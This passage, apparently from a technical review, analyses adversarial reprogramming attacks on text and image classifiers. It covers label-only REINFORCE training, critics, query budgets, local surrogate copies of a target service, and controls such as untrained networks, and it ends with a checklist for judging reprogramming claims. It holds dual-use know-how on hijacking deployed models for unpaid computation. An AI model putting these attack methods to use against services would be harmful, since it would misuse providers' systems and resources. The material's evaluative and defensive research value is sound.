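| Translation task | Reference training only | REINFORCE, simple baseline | REINFORCE, critic as baseline | Actor-critic |
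|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, convolutional encoder | 19.33 | 20.92 | 22.24 | 21.66 |
| German–English, recurrent encoder | 25.82 | – | 27.42 | 27.27 |
| English–French, with continued reference training | 29.33 | – | 29.83 | 30.85 |

The critic helped in all three tasks, but on the German data it helped slightly more as a baseline than in the full actor-critic method. The researchers suspect that noise in the gradient prevented overfitting there, since the German dataset has only 153,000 sentence pairs, while the French one has more than 12 million. They also trained networks to correct misspelled text, with practically unlimited data. The actor-critic method made fewer errors in three of four settings and about the same number in the fourth.

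The label-only attack has between 1,600 and 4,361 training texts. If the explanation is right, the critic should first serve as a baseline, which also avoids bias from the critic's errors. Even the actor-critic paper concludes that the noise of REINFORCE can often be reduced enough to make it practical.

### Independent draws change what a critic needs to read

The rest of this comparison with the attack is analysis, which nobody appears to have tested on reprogramming.

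A translation model chooses each word based on the words it has already produced, whereas the adversarial program draws each word independently. But the other words still affect the classifier's output, so a critic may need them as input.

A critic that reads only the surname cannot learn to tell good words from bad ones through temporal-difference learning. The average of its values, weighted by their probabilities, is the expected reward for the whole text at every position. In the example with Oh, this average is −0.08 for both the "O" and the "h". The prediction at the next position is therefore the same whichever word the program has just drawn, so training towards it cannot teach the critic which words are better. The critic has to read the words drawn so far or learn from the final rewards. Learning from the final rewards worked badly in translation, but it may work better here because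 the sequences are much shorter. An average surname has 6.5 letters, while the limit for the translations was 50 words.

Independent draws also have an advantage. When a translation model uses a baseline, the baseline for a word may depend on the earlier words but not on the later ones, because the word influences them. In the attack, the baseline for position $i$ may depend on all the other words, written $s_{-i}$:

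$$\mathbb{E}\left[b(s_{-i})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_i(s_i)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[b(s_{-i})\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_i(s_i)\right] = 0.$$

The averages are for a given text, and the second is zero for the same reason as in the earlier proof. In "city animal", a critic given "city" as input can predict a reward of −1 whatever the program draws for the "h". Subtracting this prediction leaves 0, so the update doesn't make "animal" less likely, as it would with a baseline that depends only on the surname.

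Such a critic needs no additional queries, because it learns from rewards the attacker has already obtained. Getting rewards for unfinished sequences would require more queries. The attacker would have to send the classifier the first word, then the first two, and so on, using ten queries for a ten-word sequence.

### Working without a reference

For a given surname or tweet, many word sequences would work as input to the classifier, but the attacker knows none of them in advance. The attacker therefore has no reference sequences to train the program on before reinforcement learning starts, or to give the critic as input.

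A critic could read the correct label instead. The label gives less guidance than a reference translation, which shows which words to use. But with a fixed classifier, the sequence and the correct label determine the reward, so a critic that reads both has all the information it needs, provided it can learn how the classifier behaves.

Such a critic is in effect a local copy of the target model. The attacker could train it on the returned classes, which contain more information than the rewards. When the right answer is ENTITY and the classifier returns HUMAN, REINFORCE uses only a reward of −1. A local copy would also learn that the sequence produces HUMAN, which is useful for Portuguese names. By the earlier estimate, a full run on the tweets would supply 800,000 labelled sequences. With only two classes, a reward of −1 already identifies the returned class, so a copy would help only by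 reusing old queries.

With a good copy of the service, the attacker could drop REINFORCE and train the program by gradient descent with Gumbel-Softmax. The finished program would still send its sequences to the real service, unlike AReS, which reprograms a local model and stops using the service. During training, the program might find sequences on which the copy is wrong. To limit this, the attacker would have to keep querying the service with the program's latest output and retrain the copy on the responses.

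An attacker who already has a similar classifier could train a program on it and use that program as the starting point for label-only training. The two classifiers would need to share most of their vocabulary, and the attacker would need to match their classes. Whether a program for one text classifier works on another is an open question, but the attacker could test this with 200 queries by running the locally trained program on 200 labelled surnames. If it gets 40% right, label-only training starts well above the 20% expected from guessing, but a score of 20% would mean the local training has probably not helped.

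### Building an output in steps

Bachman and Precup built a model that fills in missing parts of images. It makes a first guess at the missing pixels and then revises it several times, each time using the previous guess and the known pixels. One version adds a correction to the previous guess, and another replaces the guess completely.

A second model, the guide, helps in training. The guide sees the complete image, so it can choose revisions that lead to the right answer. The main model sees only the known pixels and learns to choose the same revisions. With $q$ for the guide, $p$ for the main model and $\ell$ for the cost of the final guess, training minimises

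$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] + \lambda\,\text{div}(q,p),$$

where div measures how much their choices differ. This term trains the main model to imitate the guide, and it also discourages the guide from making choices that the main model could not make without seeing the answer.

On handwritten digits with a hidden square of 14 by 14 pixels, the corrections version scored 177 after six steps and the replacement version 183. A recurrent model using 16 corrections scored 170, and an autoencoder that repeatedly re-estimated the missing pixels scored 374. Lower scores are better because they mean the model assigned a higher probability to the true pixels.

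These models' steps are continuous numbers, and the researchers trained them by backpropagation with the true pixels available. A label-only attacker could borrow the idea but would have to replace the training procedure.

In a reprogramming attack, the guide could be a second program that sees the correct label. Its task would be easy because handling five languages requires only five sequences, one for each class that the label mapping uses. The main program could then learn from the guide by ordinary gradient descent, without queries, since the attacker can compute the difference between the guide's word probabilities and the main program's.

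Imitation is the hard part because the program sees only five letters at a time, and the same five letters may occur in both Dutch and Scottish names. The program would learn to choose words typical of ENTITY where the letters look Korean and words typical of HUMAN where they look Portuguese. This might classify surnames quite well, but the target model would do little more than tally these word choices, so high accuracy would be weak evidence that the attack uses what the model has learned.

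Revision is less attractive for an attacker. The program could send a draft, see which class the model returns, and choose a better sequence. During training, this resembles what REINFORCE already does over repeated passes. After training, the attacker doesn't know the right class, so they can't tell from the returned label whether the draft needs correcting. A program could still learn to use the label, but six drafts would take six queries for every input.

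### SeqGAN and the price of random completions

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, judge unfinished sequences without a learned critic. Neekhara and colleagues cite this work when they set up the attack as reinforcement learning, but not when they propose a way to stabilise it.

SeqGAN trains a generator to produce text or music that a second network, the discriminator, takes for real. The discriminator scores only complete sequences. To judge a word in the middle, the generator completes the sequence at random $N$ times from that point, and the average of the $N$ scores becomes the word's value. A sequence of $T$ words then takes

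$$N(T-1)+1$$

evaluations, because the last word needs no completion.

Yu and colleagues run the discriminator on their own computers, so these evaluations cost little, but in the attack each one would be a query. A ten-word sequence with four completions of each partial sequence would take 37 queries. This would raise the estimate for a full run on the tweets from 800,000 queries to 29.6 million, which would cost about $30,000 to $59,000 at the image services' prices and take 34 days at ten queries a second.

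The attacker would do better to use the same 37 queries on 37 new sequences for the same text. For example, a text might succeed 90% of the time regardless of which of two equally likely words is chosen. With the mean reward subtracted, four completions would reduce the variance of the update from 0.09 to 0.0225 at best, while averaging over 37 new sequences would reduce it to 0.0024. New sequences are also better when the word matters, because completions average out only the words that follow it and still rely on a single draw of the word itself and the words before it.

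SeqGAN also has a stability problem that could affect anyone who trains a local copy of the target model. When the generator trained for many steps between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training was more stable when the discriminator got more training and more generated examples. In the label-only attack, the target model cannot cause this problem because it never changes, but a local copy could, because it has to stay accurate on the sequences the program currently produces.

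SeqGAN doesn't escape the need for references either. Its generator first learns to reproduce real sequences, and only then starts the reinforcement learning.

### StablePrompt's value head and anchor

*StablePrompt* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied a critic to a problem closer to reprogramming. It trained one language model, the agent, to write prompts for another, whose parameters stay fixed. For classification, the reward is 10 times the accuracy plus 0.1 times the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. Accuracy needs only labels, but the gap, which ranks prompts of equal accuracy, requires scores. According to the paper, leaving out the gap made the results worse.

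The training algorithm is a form of proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent has an additional output, the value head, which learns to predict the reward, and PPO compares the actual reward with this prediction. PPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a word's probability. It does this by clipping the ratio of the new probability to the old one, here to between 0.8 and 1.2.

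Kwon and colleagues penalize the agent for moving away from an earlier version of itself, called the anchor. Every five steps, they compare the agent with the anchor. If the agent has clearly improved, it becomes the new anchor, and if it has fallen too far behind, training returns to the existing anchor. They also compare this method with penalties for moving away from the previous step and from the original model.

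| Penalty measured from | Average accuracy as printed | Average of the six task results |
|---|---|---|
| The previous step | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| The original model | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| The anchor | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The printed averages for the first two rows do not match the paper's own results for the six tasks. Recomputing them reduces the anchor's lead over the original model from 2.2 points to 1.4. The standard deviation between runs averaged about 1.9 points for both, so the anchor did not make the results more consistent. With the penalty measured from the previous step, the standard deviation averaged about 3 points, mostly because of one task.

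All three versions have a value head, so this experiment tests the effect of the penalty but not of the critic. The comparison with RLPrompt, the method of Deng and colleagues, doesn't isolate the critic's effect either. StablePrompt averaged 76.4% and RLPrompt 61.3%, but StablePrompt's agent was a language model with 7 billion parameters, while RLPrompt's had 1.5 billion. The researchers also tried the five prompts with the highest rewards on the test data and reported the best result, which inflates the accuracy of both methods.

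A variant that writes a new prompt for each question is closer to reprogramming, because its reward comes from a single example. It raised accuracy from 56.3% to 57.5% on a broad set of exam questions and from 72.2% to 78.7% on a set of science questions. But the agent was the same type of model as the target and could have answered the questions itself, so an attacker who wants free computation would gain nothing from this method.

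The anchor would be easy to add to a label-only attack. The attacker can compute the penalty from the two tables of word probabilities without queries. If chance moves the probabilities of three words from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the penalty for that position is 0.37 times the weight the attacker gives it. Each comparison of the program with the anchor on a validation set of 400 examples takes 400 queries. Neekhara and colleagues already kept the best version, but the anchor would also return training to it after a collapse.

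PPO could also need fewer queries than plain REINFORCE, which requires new sequences after every update. PPO limits the size of its updates, so it is safer to train several times on the same batch of rewards.

### Evidence on training with and without a critic

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out that GRPO, which works without a critic, typically gives every token in a sequence the same credit. GRPO therefore can't give "city" and "animal" different credit in the example above.

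*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of the two approaches. It covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, on control problems, short mathematics problems and long terminal tasks. PPO, which uses a critic, generally did better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic's predictions, and it matched versions that relied on them only lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks.

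The published label-only attack used batches of four or eight texts, and on this evidence such small batches favour a critic. But its sequences are short and its words don't depend on each other, so a critic is less useful than in a long terminal task. Wei and colleagues also trained the models that produce the answers, rather than inputs for a fixed classifier. A search found no similar comparison for inputs to fixed classifiers or language models, though one may exist.

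A direct test could use the surname classifier built on an ordinary LSTM and reprogrammed to sort questions, because label-only training fell furthest behind gradient training there. It could compare a running average for each text, a critic used as a baseline, and the full actor-critic method, with the same number of queries and at least five random seeds for each. The running average should come first, because if it closes most of the gap, a critic has little left to improve.

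## Measuring the loss without gradients and checking what did the work

Only one set of experiments measures how much accuracy an attacker on text classifiers loses by seeing only the classifier's predicted labels. Neekhara and colleagues ran each of their fifteen attacks with both white-box and label-only access. The target networks were an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM) and a convolutional network (CNN). They also repeated the white-box attack on networks with random parameters, and the last column of the table shows those results.

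| Target | Original task | New task | Labels only | White-box | Gap | White-box, untrained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Questions | Names-5 | 80.96% | 97.03% | 16.07 | 44.33% |
| LSTM | Questions | Arabic tweets | 73.50% | 87.50% | 14.00 | 50.00% |
| LSTM | Names-18 | Questions | 68.56% | 95.23% | 26.67 | 28.23% |
| LSTM | Names-18 | Arabic tweets | 83.00% | 84.75% | 1.75 | 51.50% |
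| LSTM | IMDB | Arabic tweets | 80.75% | 88.25% | 7.50 | 50.50% |
| Bi-LSTM | Questions | Names-5 | 93.51% | 99.66% | 6.15 | 63.14% |
| Bi-LSTM | Questions | Arabic tweets | 81.75% | 83.50% | 1.75 | 70.00% |
| Bi-LSTM | Names-18 | Questions | 94.96% | 97.15% | 2.19 | 80.01% |
| Bi-LSTM | Names-18 | Arabic tweets | 78.75% | 84.25% | 5.50 | 69.25% |
| Bi-LSTM | IMDB | Arabic tweets | 83.25% | 86.75% | 3.50 | 84.00% |
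| CNN | Questions | Names-5 | 88.90% | 99.22% | 10.32 | 93.06% |
| CNN | Questions | Arabic tweets | 82.25% | 87.25% | 5.00 | 76.25% |
| CNN | Names-18 | Questions | 71.03% | 97.61% | 26.58 | 33.45% |
| CNN | Names-18 | Arabic tweets | 80.75% | 86.50% | 5.75 | 60.00% |
| CNN | IMDB | Arabic tweets | 84.00% | 87.00% | 3.00 | 84.25% |

White-box training did better in every pair, averaging 90.8% accuracy against 81.7% for black-box training. The gap was largest when the new task was sorting questions and the target was the LSTM or the CNN. On the LSTM, the gap was 291 of the 1,091 test questions.

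With gradients, the three networks were about equally easy to reprogram, averaging between 90% and 92%. With labels alone, the average fell by 13.2 points on the LSTM, 10.1 on the CNN and only 3.8 on the Bi-LSTM. A good white-box result therefore doesn't reliably predict how well the label-only attack will do on the same model. The Bi-LSTM also reached 95.0% on the questions with labels alone, so labels can provide enough information for that task. The low scores on the other two networks probably come from the training.

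### How far to trust the small gaps

A test on 400 tweets is not very precise. If a program's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02,$$

or 2 percentage points. The difference between two such measurements has a standard error of nearly 3 points if their errors are independent. Four of the nine gaps on the tweets are 3.5 points or less, and the smallest, 1.75 points, is a difference of seven tweets. On its own, none of these four shows that gradients helped.

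The fifteen pairs are more convincing together. If white-box and label-only training were equally good, white-box training would win all fifteen about once in 33,000 tries. That figure assumes the pairs are independent, but they share test sets and target models. Still, the dependence would have to be strong to make the overall result doubtful.

The standard error accounts only for the sampling of test texts, not for differences between random seeds. Because there is only one figure per pair, a gap of 26 points could be typical or the result of one bad run.

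Two details of the data are also worth checking for anyone who repeats the experiments. First, the 1,600 training tweets and 400 test tweets make up the whole dataset of 2,000, so the validation tweets must have come from one of these two sets. If they came from the test set, picking the best of up to 500 versions would have inflated all the scores, probably the label-only scores most, because REINFORCE fluctuates more. Second, ordinary networks identify a surname's language with about 97.8% accuracy on Names-18, which seems remarkably high for 18 languages and seven-letter names, so it would be worth looking for names that occur in both the training and test sets.

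### Access, feedback and training method all change at once

The experiments can't show how much of the average 9-point loss comes from hiding a model's probabilities. The label-only attacker lacks both the gradients and the probabilities, so it also uses a different training algorithm with a coarser measure of success. On the film-review classifiers, the label-only program could choose from only 1,000 words, while the white-box program had 10,000.

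One more REINFORCE run per pair, with a reward based on the probability of the right class, would help separate these effects. The difference in accuracy between this run and the label-only run would measure the effect of withholding probabilities, which a service owner needs to know when deciding whether to return them. The remaining difference from the white-box result would measure the effect of training without gradients. Image experiments give no typical value for this second difference, since attacks with score access fell short of gradient training by anywhere from less than one point to more than 30.

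The 9-point loss also depends on how well REINFORCE was tuned. Adding a baseline or using larger batches might reduce it, still without access to gradients.

### A small classifier with no target model

High accuracy does not show that the target model contributed much. To check its contribution, Neekhara and colleagues trained a one-layer CNN directly on each new task. The CNN processes five tokens at a time, as the adversarial program does, and averages its results over the text. They also trained full networks of the three target types on the same tasks.

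| New task | One-layer CNN | Full networks, trained directly | White-box reprogramming | Label-only reprogramming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names-5 | 71.5% | 99.8–99.9% | 97.0–99.7% | 81.0–93.5% |
| Questions | 83.8% | 96.7–98.3% | 95.2–97.6% | 68.6–95.0% |
| Arabic tweets | 74.8% | 87.3–88.8% | 83.5–88.3% | 73.5–84.0% |

White-box reprogramming beat the one-layer CNN in all fifteen cases, by at least 8.75 points. The best label-only attack on each task also beat it, as Neekhara and colleagues write, but three of the fifteen label-only runs fell below it. An LSTM question classifier reprogrammed to classify tweets fell short by only five tweets. The LSTM and the CNN reprogrammed to classify questions fell short by 15 and 13 points. In such cases, an attacker would get better accuracy by training the small classifier, which requires no queries.

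Neekhara and colleagues conclude from the comparison with the one-layer CNN that the program "exploits the learned feature representation of the victim model", but this doesn't follow. An untrained network has no learned features to exploit, yet in four of the fifteen pairs, a program combined with an untrained network also beat the one-layer CNN. On the surnames, it scored 93.1% against the CNN's 71.5%.

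This is probably because the program's word choices, when tallied, already classify better than the one-layer CNN. A stricter control would keep the program but replace the target model with a fixed tally. The tester would assign each output word to one of the new classes at random, take the majority class as the prediction, and train the program by gradient descent as usual. Any accuracy the attack achieves beyond this control's would have to come from the target model.

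The one-layer CNN is still useful for judging whether an attack is worthwhile, and so is the comparison with the full networks. White-box reprogramming comes close to the full networks in accuracy but clearly beats none of them. The film-review LSTM classified four more tweets correctly than an LSTM trained directly on the tweets, but that difference is well within the sampling error. On these tasks, then, an attacker would gain no accuracy, only whatever computation the target model's owner pays for.

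### Text classifiers that were never trained

Attacking an untrained copy of the target model tests whether training on the original task matters. With white-box access, average accuracy fell from 90.8% on the trained networks to 62.5% on the untrained ones, but results varied widely between cases.

On the untrained LSTM, the three attacks for the tweets scored between 50.0% and 51.5%, no better than guessing, so their success on the trained LSTM depended on its training. Training mattered much less for the film-review classifiers. An untrained Bi-LSTM reached 84.0% on the Arabic tweets and an untrained CNN reached 84.25%, and training the networks on English film reviews added only 2.75 points to each. About 93% of the improvement over guessing was therefore available without that training, so at most a small part of it came from knowledge of sentiment learned from the reviews.

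A network with random parameters still gives different outputs for different words. Training can find which of the 10,000 available words push the output towards each class. The program then uses those words wherever a tweet looks positive or negative, so it does most of the classifying itself.

In three pairs, white-box training on the untrained network scored higher than label-only training on the trained one. For the surnames and the CNN, the margin was 38 of 909 names. For the tweets and the film-review classifiers, it was three tweets on the Bi-LSTM and one on the CNN, so those two are effectively ties. In all three pairs, the label-only accuracy is no higher than a program can reach on an untrained network, so it cannot by itself show that the target model's training contributed.

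It doesn't show the opposite either, because the two attacks have different access to the target network. A label-only attacker might depend heavily on a trained target, since an untrained network may give nearly every random string the same label. A label-only attack on an untrained network would settle this, but Neekhara and colleagues report only the white-box version.

### Untrained image networks and shuffled digits

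Elsayed and colleagues ran a similar control in 2018. They tried to reprogram six image networks with random parameters to read MNIST digits. They also tested whether trained networks need the digits to look like images at all, by scrambling the pixels of each digit. (The order must have been the same for every digit, since otherwise there would be little left to recognise.)

| Target model | Trained, ordinary digits | Trained, shuffled digits | Untrained, ordinary digits |
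|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.53% | 97.09% | 45.39% |
| Inception V4 | 96.46% | 97.15% | 18.61% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.44% | 96.83% | 11.35% |
| ResNet V2, 152 layers | 95.34% | 96.91% | 10.32% |
| ResNet V2, 101 layers | 96.64% | 96.78% | 17.56% |
| ResNet V2, 50 layers | 94.96% | 97.17% | 93.25% |

Shuffling the pixels did not hurt accuracy, which was slightly higher on the shuffled digits in four of the six networks. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that similarity between the original and new data does not explain why reprogramming works. That seems right for this task, because the networks can't have been using learned features for edges and shapes when the shuffled digits have none. However, MNIST is an easy test. A classifier that just adds up weighted pixels already gets most digits right, and it does equally well whatever order the pixels are in. The result may not carry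 over to photographs, where the arrangement of pixels matters much more.

Four of the six untrained networks stayed below 20% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Elsayed and colleagues take this as evidence that the original task matters. Together, the two results are puzzling because training on ImageNet seems necessary even though nothing in the new data resembles ImageNet.

Elsayed and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. Random parameters may be badly scaled, so that signals fade or blow up in the network, while training leaves the parameters better conditioned. The success with the smallest ResNet is hard to explain if untrained networks lack something essential. The comparison was also uneven, because the attacks on the two larger ResNets processed 4.8 million images when the networks were untrained and 24 million when they were trained. That difference can't fully explain the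 results, because the attack on the untrained Inception V4 processed 20 million images and still failed.

### Gradient alignment as a predictor

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, tried to find out what makes the difference. They start from a linear approximation. Let $\delta$ be the program, with each pixel value between −1 and 1, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss for image $i$ at the pixels that the program may change. The average loss over $n$ images is then roughly

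$$L(\delta) \approx L(0) + \delta^{\top} g, \qquad g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i.$$

The best program under this approximation sets every pixel to −1 or 1, whichever is opposite in sign to the entry of $g$. It lowers the loss by $\lVert g \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This sum is large when the program has many pixels and when the images agree on how each pixel should change. Zheng and colleagues measure the agreement by

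$$r = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert_1}.$$

For example, suppose there are two pixels, and two images with the gradients (2, −1) and (1, 3). The gradients have the same sign at the first pixel and opposite signs at the second. The average gradient is (1.5, 1), whose absolute values add up to 2.5. The separate sums are 3 and 4, with an average of 3.5, so $r$ is 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. If no two images have gradients of opposite sign at any pixel, $r$ is 1.

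Zheng and colleagues wrongly add that gradients at right angles to each other are enough to make $r$ equal 1, and that this is likely in large images. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their $r$ is 0.5. For $n$ independent random gradients, $r$ shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

They tested the idea on fourteen reprogramming tasks with AlexNet, EfficientNet and a small network called CWNet, using 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Some of the target models had learned ImageNet, some had learned ordinary or Chinese handwritten digits, and some were untrained. These eight tasks show the range:

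| Original task | New task | Network | Accuracy | $r$ before training the program | $r$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 98.1% | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | MNIST | EfficientNet | 90.6% | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | AlexNet | 49.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | AlexNet | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
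| Chinese digits | MNIST | CWNet | 19.1% | 92.8% | 4.8% |
| None (untrained) | MNIST | AlexNet | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| None (untrained) | MNIST | EfficientNet | 11.8% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

Across the fourteen tasks, accuracy and the final value of $r$ had a correlation of 0.98. But the attacker can compute the final value only after training the program, and by then it is easier to measure the accuracy. The initial value would be useful for prediction, but its correlation with accuracy was not significant. The two tasks with by far the highest initial alignment were among the failures.

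Those two failures occur because, before the program is trained, the target model responds similarly to different digits in an empty frame and puts nearly all of them in the same class. The gradients then agree because they all point away from that class. Following them helps a program move every image out of the class, but reprogramming has to send different images to different classes. A linear approximation of the loss cannot capture this, for the same reason that an added pattern cannot reprogram a linear model.

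Englert and Lazić criticize the measure on much the same grounds. They find the correlation after reprogramming unsurprising and see no clear way to predict success from it.

### Does it matter how similar the tasks are?

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that similarity between the original and new tasks has no real effect on reprogramming. For example, a network trained on Chinese digits could not be reprogrammed to classify MNIST digits, while networks trained on photographs could. They suggest that reprogramming works best when the target model has learned something complex and the new task is simple.

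Their measure of similarity is weak, though. They used the accuracy on the new task before adding a program, with classes paired in a fixed order, and found about 10% nearly everywhere. With arbitrary pairs, even two very similar tasks would score about 10%. For example, if the mapping pairs "dog" with a shark, a model that recognises every dog is marked wrong on all of them.

They argued that a better label mapping would not change their conclusions. In the tasks that failed, the model put almost all the images in a few classes before training, so a mapping based on those predictions could get at most three of the ten digits right. This argument is fair for digits, but it does not extend to tasks with counterparts among the original classes, such as breeds of cats and dogs, where Cai and colleagues later gained more than 50 points from the mapping alone.

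The number of program pixels also mattered. When Zheng and colleagues shrank the frame from 224 to 64 pixels on a side, EfficientNet's accuracy on MNIST fell from 90.6% to 70.6%, tripling the number of errors. They still call the effect of frame size marginal compared with that of alignment.

### Random networks can be reprogrammed

Englert and Lazić prove that an adversarial program exists for certain random networks, and then find such programs in practice. This is evidence against the view that untrained networks resist reprogramming.

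The proof concerns networks with one layer of hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its total input is negative. The new task has two classes, represented by two opposite patterns, and each example is a noisy copy of one of them. The idea is to switch off the units that push the output toward the wrong class. Suppose the output should be positive for pattern A and negative for its opposite, B. Units 1 and 3 respond to A, and units 2 and 4 respond to B, all with a strength of 1. The network adds the outputs of units 1 and 2 and subtracts those of units 3 and 4.

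Without a program, A activates units 1 and 3 and B activates units 2 and 4, and each pair cancels out. A program that lowers the inputs of units 2 and 3 by 2 keeps both off, so A gives +1, from unit 1, and B gives −1, from unit 4. If there are no more hidden units than pixels, the attacker can solve linear equations for a pattern that shifts every unit by the desired amount. In large random networks, the helpful units outweigh the noise, and expected accuracy can come as close to 100% as desired, provided the network's width and the task's difficulty stay within certain limits.

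This shows only that a program exists for someone who knows all the parameters, not that gradient descent would find it or that anything similar holds for deep networks.

A second theorem shows that training a network can make it harder to reprogram. On data whose two classes are very cleanly separated, unlimited training drives each hidden unit to one of two directions or to zero. Such a network can no longer do much besides its original task. Let $d$ be the number of pixels, $1/2 - \tau$ the chance that noise flips a pixel, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between the direction of the new task and the one the network has learned. If $c$ is negative under the chosen label mapping, no program can achieve an accuracy above

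$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}e^{-2d\tau^2c^2}.$$

With 784 pixels, $\tau = 0.1$ and $c = -0.5$, the limit is 51%. But for a new task in a random direction, $c^2$ is typically about $1/784$, and the limit rises to 99%. The theorem is therefore a real obstacle only for tasks whose direction clearly opposes what the network has learned. Reversing the label mapping makes $c$ positive, so an attacker who can choose the mapping after seeing the task can avoid the obstacle. Englert and Lazić leave it to future work to test whether long training causes such failures in practice.

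### Setting the scale of an untrained network

Englert and Lazić's experiments address the suspicion about badly scaled parameters. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the signals passing through them, using averages and variances recorded during training. In an untrained network, the recorded average is 0 and the variance 1 by default, so these layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić sent one batch of 50 random-noise images through each untrained network so that the layers would record the averages and variances of the resulting signals. They then left each network unchanged while training an adversarial program for MNIST.

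They tried two layouts. One puts the digit inside a frame, as in 2018, and the other enlarges the digit to the full size of the input and blends it faintly with the program, here at a weight of 4.6%. The table gives averages over five random networks, with standard deviations in brackets, beside the 2018 figures for the same designs.

| Untrained network | 2018 | Frame, digit about a tenth of the width | Blend |
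|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4% | 77.3% (11.0) | 90.2% (1.4) |
| ResNet V2, 152 layers | 10.3% | 33.6% (25.9) | 72.0% (10.0) |
| ResNet V2, 101 layers | 17.6% | 78.3% (4.8) | 90.9% (0.7) |
| ResNet V2, 50 layers | 93.3% | 77.1% (2.9) | 88.8% (1.1) |

ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, which were not in the 2018 experiments, reached 91.1% and 91.8% with the blend, so the claim that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks doesn't hold in general. The normalisation probably accounts for much of the improvement over 2018, but the training settings also changed, so comparing with the older figures doesn't isolate its effect.

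Training the target model still helps. The trained Inception V3 misread 2.5% of the digits in 2018, compared with 9.8% for the untrained one here. Untrained networks also did worse on a harder set of Japanese characters, where the same blend gave between 42.9% and 75.6%.

Results varied so much between runs that a researcher who ran this experiment only once could have reported either success or failure. With a large digit in the frame, untrained EfficientNets averaged 51.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of 45.1. Three runs near 84% and two near 2% would produce these figures. Englert and Lazić confirm that, where the spread is large, some runs succeeded and others found nothing useful. Accuracy can fall below 10% because the network may choose one of the 990 classes that don't represent a digit.

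### What the target model's training adds

The target model's training matters far more when the program is small, because the model has to do more of the computation. In the odd-or-even digit experiment of Ye and colleagues, the program only picks one of four rotations. An attacker can try every combination of rotation and label mapping, so a failure can't be due to the method used to train the program. Trained networks had an error of at most 1.0% with the best combination, while networks with random parameters had errors of 43.6% and 50.8%, close to guessing.

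Englert and Lazić's program for a network with inputs of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable numbers. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ, but it fits the results on text, where untrained networks did best with the largest table. A program with enough adjustable numbers can use almost any sufficiently varied function, trained or not.

Theoretical work hasn't settled how much the original training should matter. *Model Reprogramming Demystified* (2025) tries to explain why success is closely tied to how good the target model is. It analyses training using a matrix that records how similarly the network responds to each pair of the new task's inputs, and characterises success by the matrix's eigenvalues. The 2025 survey by Ye and colleagues makes the connection part of its definition of reprogramming, which requires the new task to fit the model's "learned feature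 space". By that definition, the programs for random networks would not count as reprogramming, even though they satisfy the 2018 formula. Accuracy alone can support the claim that an attacker can make a model perform a new task, but the separate claim that the model's knowledge makes this possible needs a control.

### A checklist for judging a claim

The table lists what to check in a report that someone has reprogrammed a model, using the published label-only attack on text as an example. A tester can't produce an untrained copy of a commercial service's model. A public network of similar design is the nearest substitute, and the fixed tally described above needs no model.

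| What to check | What a good report contains | The label-only attack of Neekhara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What each query returned during training, and what else the attacker knew | Labels only, with a known vocabulary |
| Queries | The total for training and validation, including failed attempts at tuning | Not reported; roughly 0.8 to 2.2 million for one training run, by the earlier estimate |
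| Majority class | The accuracy of always giving the most common answer on the same test set | Apparently about 50% for the tweets; not given for surnames or questions |
| Cheap direct classifier | A small model trained on the same examples without the target model | A one-layer CNN, which beat three of the fifteen runs |
| Untrained target | The same attack, with the same access and label mapping, on a random network with sensibly scaled signals | White-box attack only |
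| Repeated seeds | At least five runs, with the spread and the number of failures | One figure per combination |
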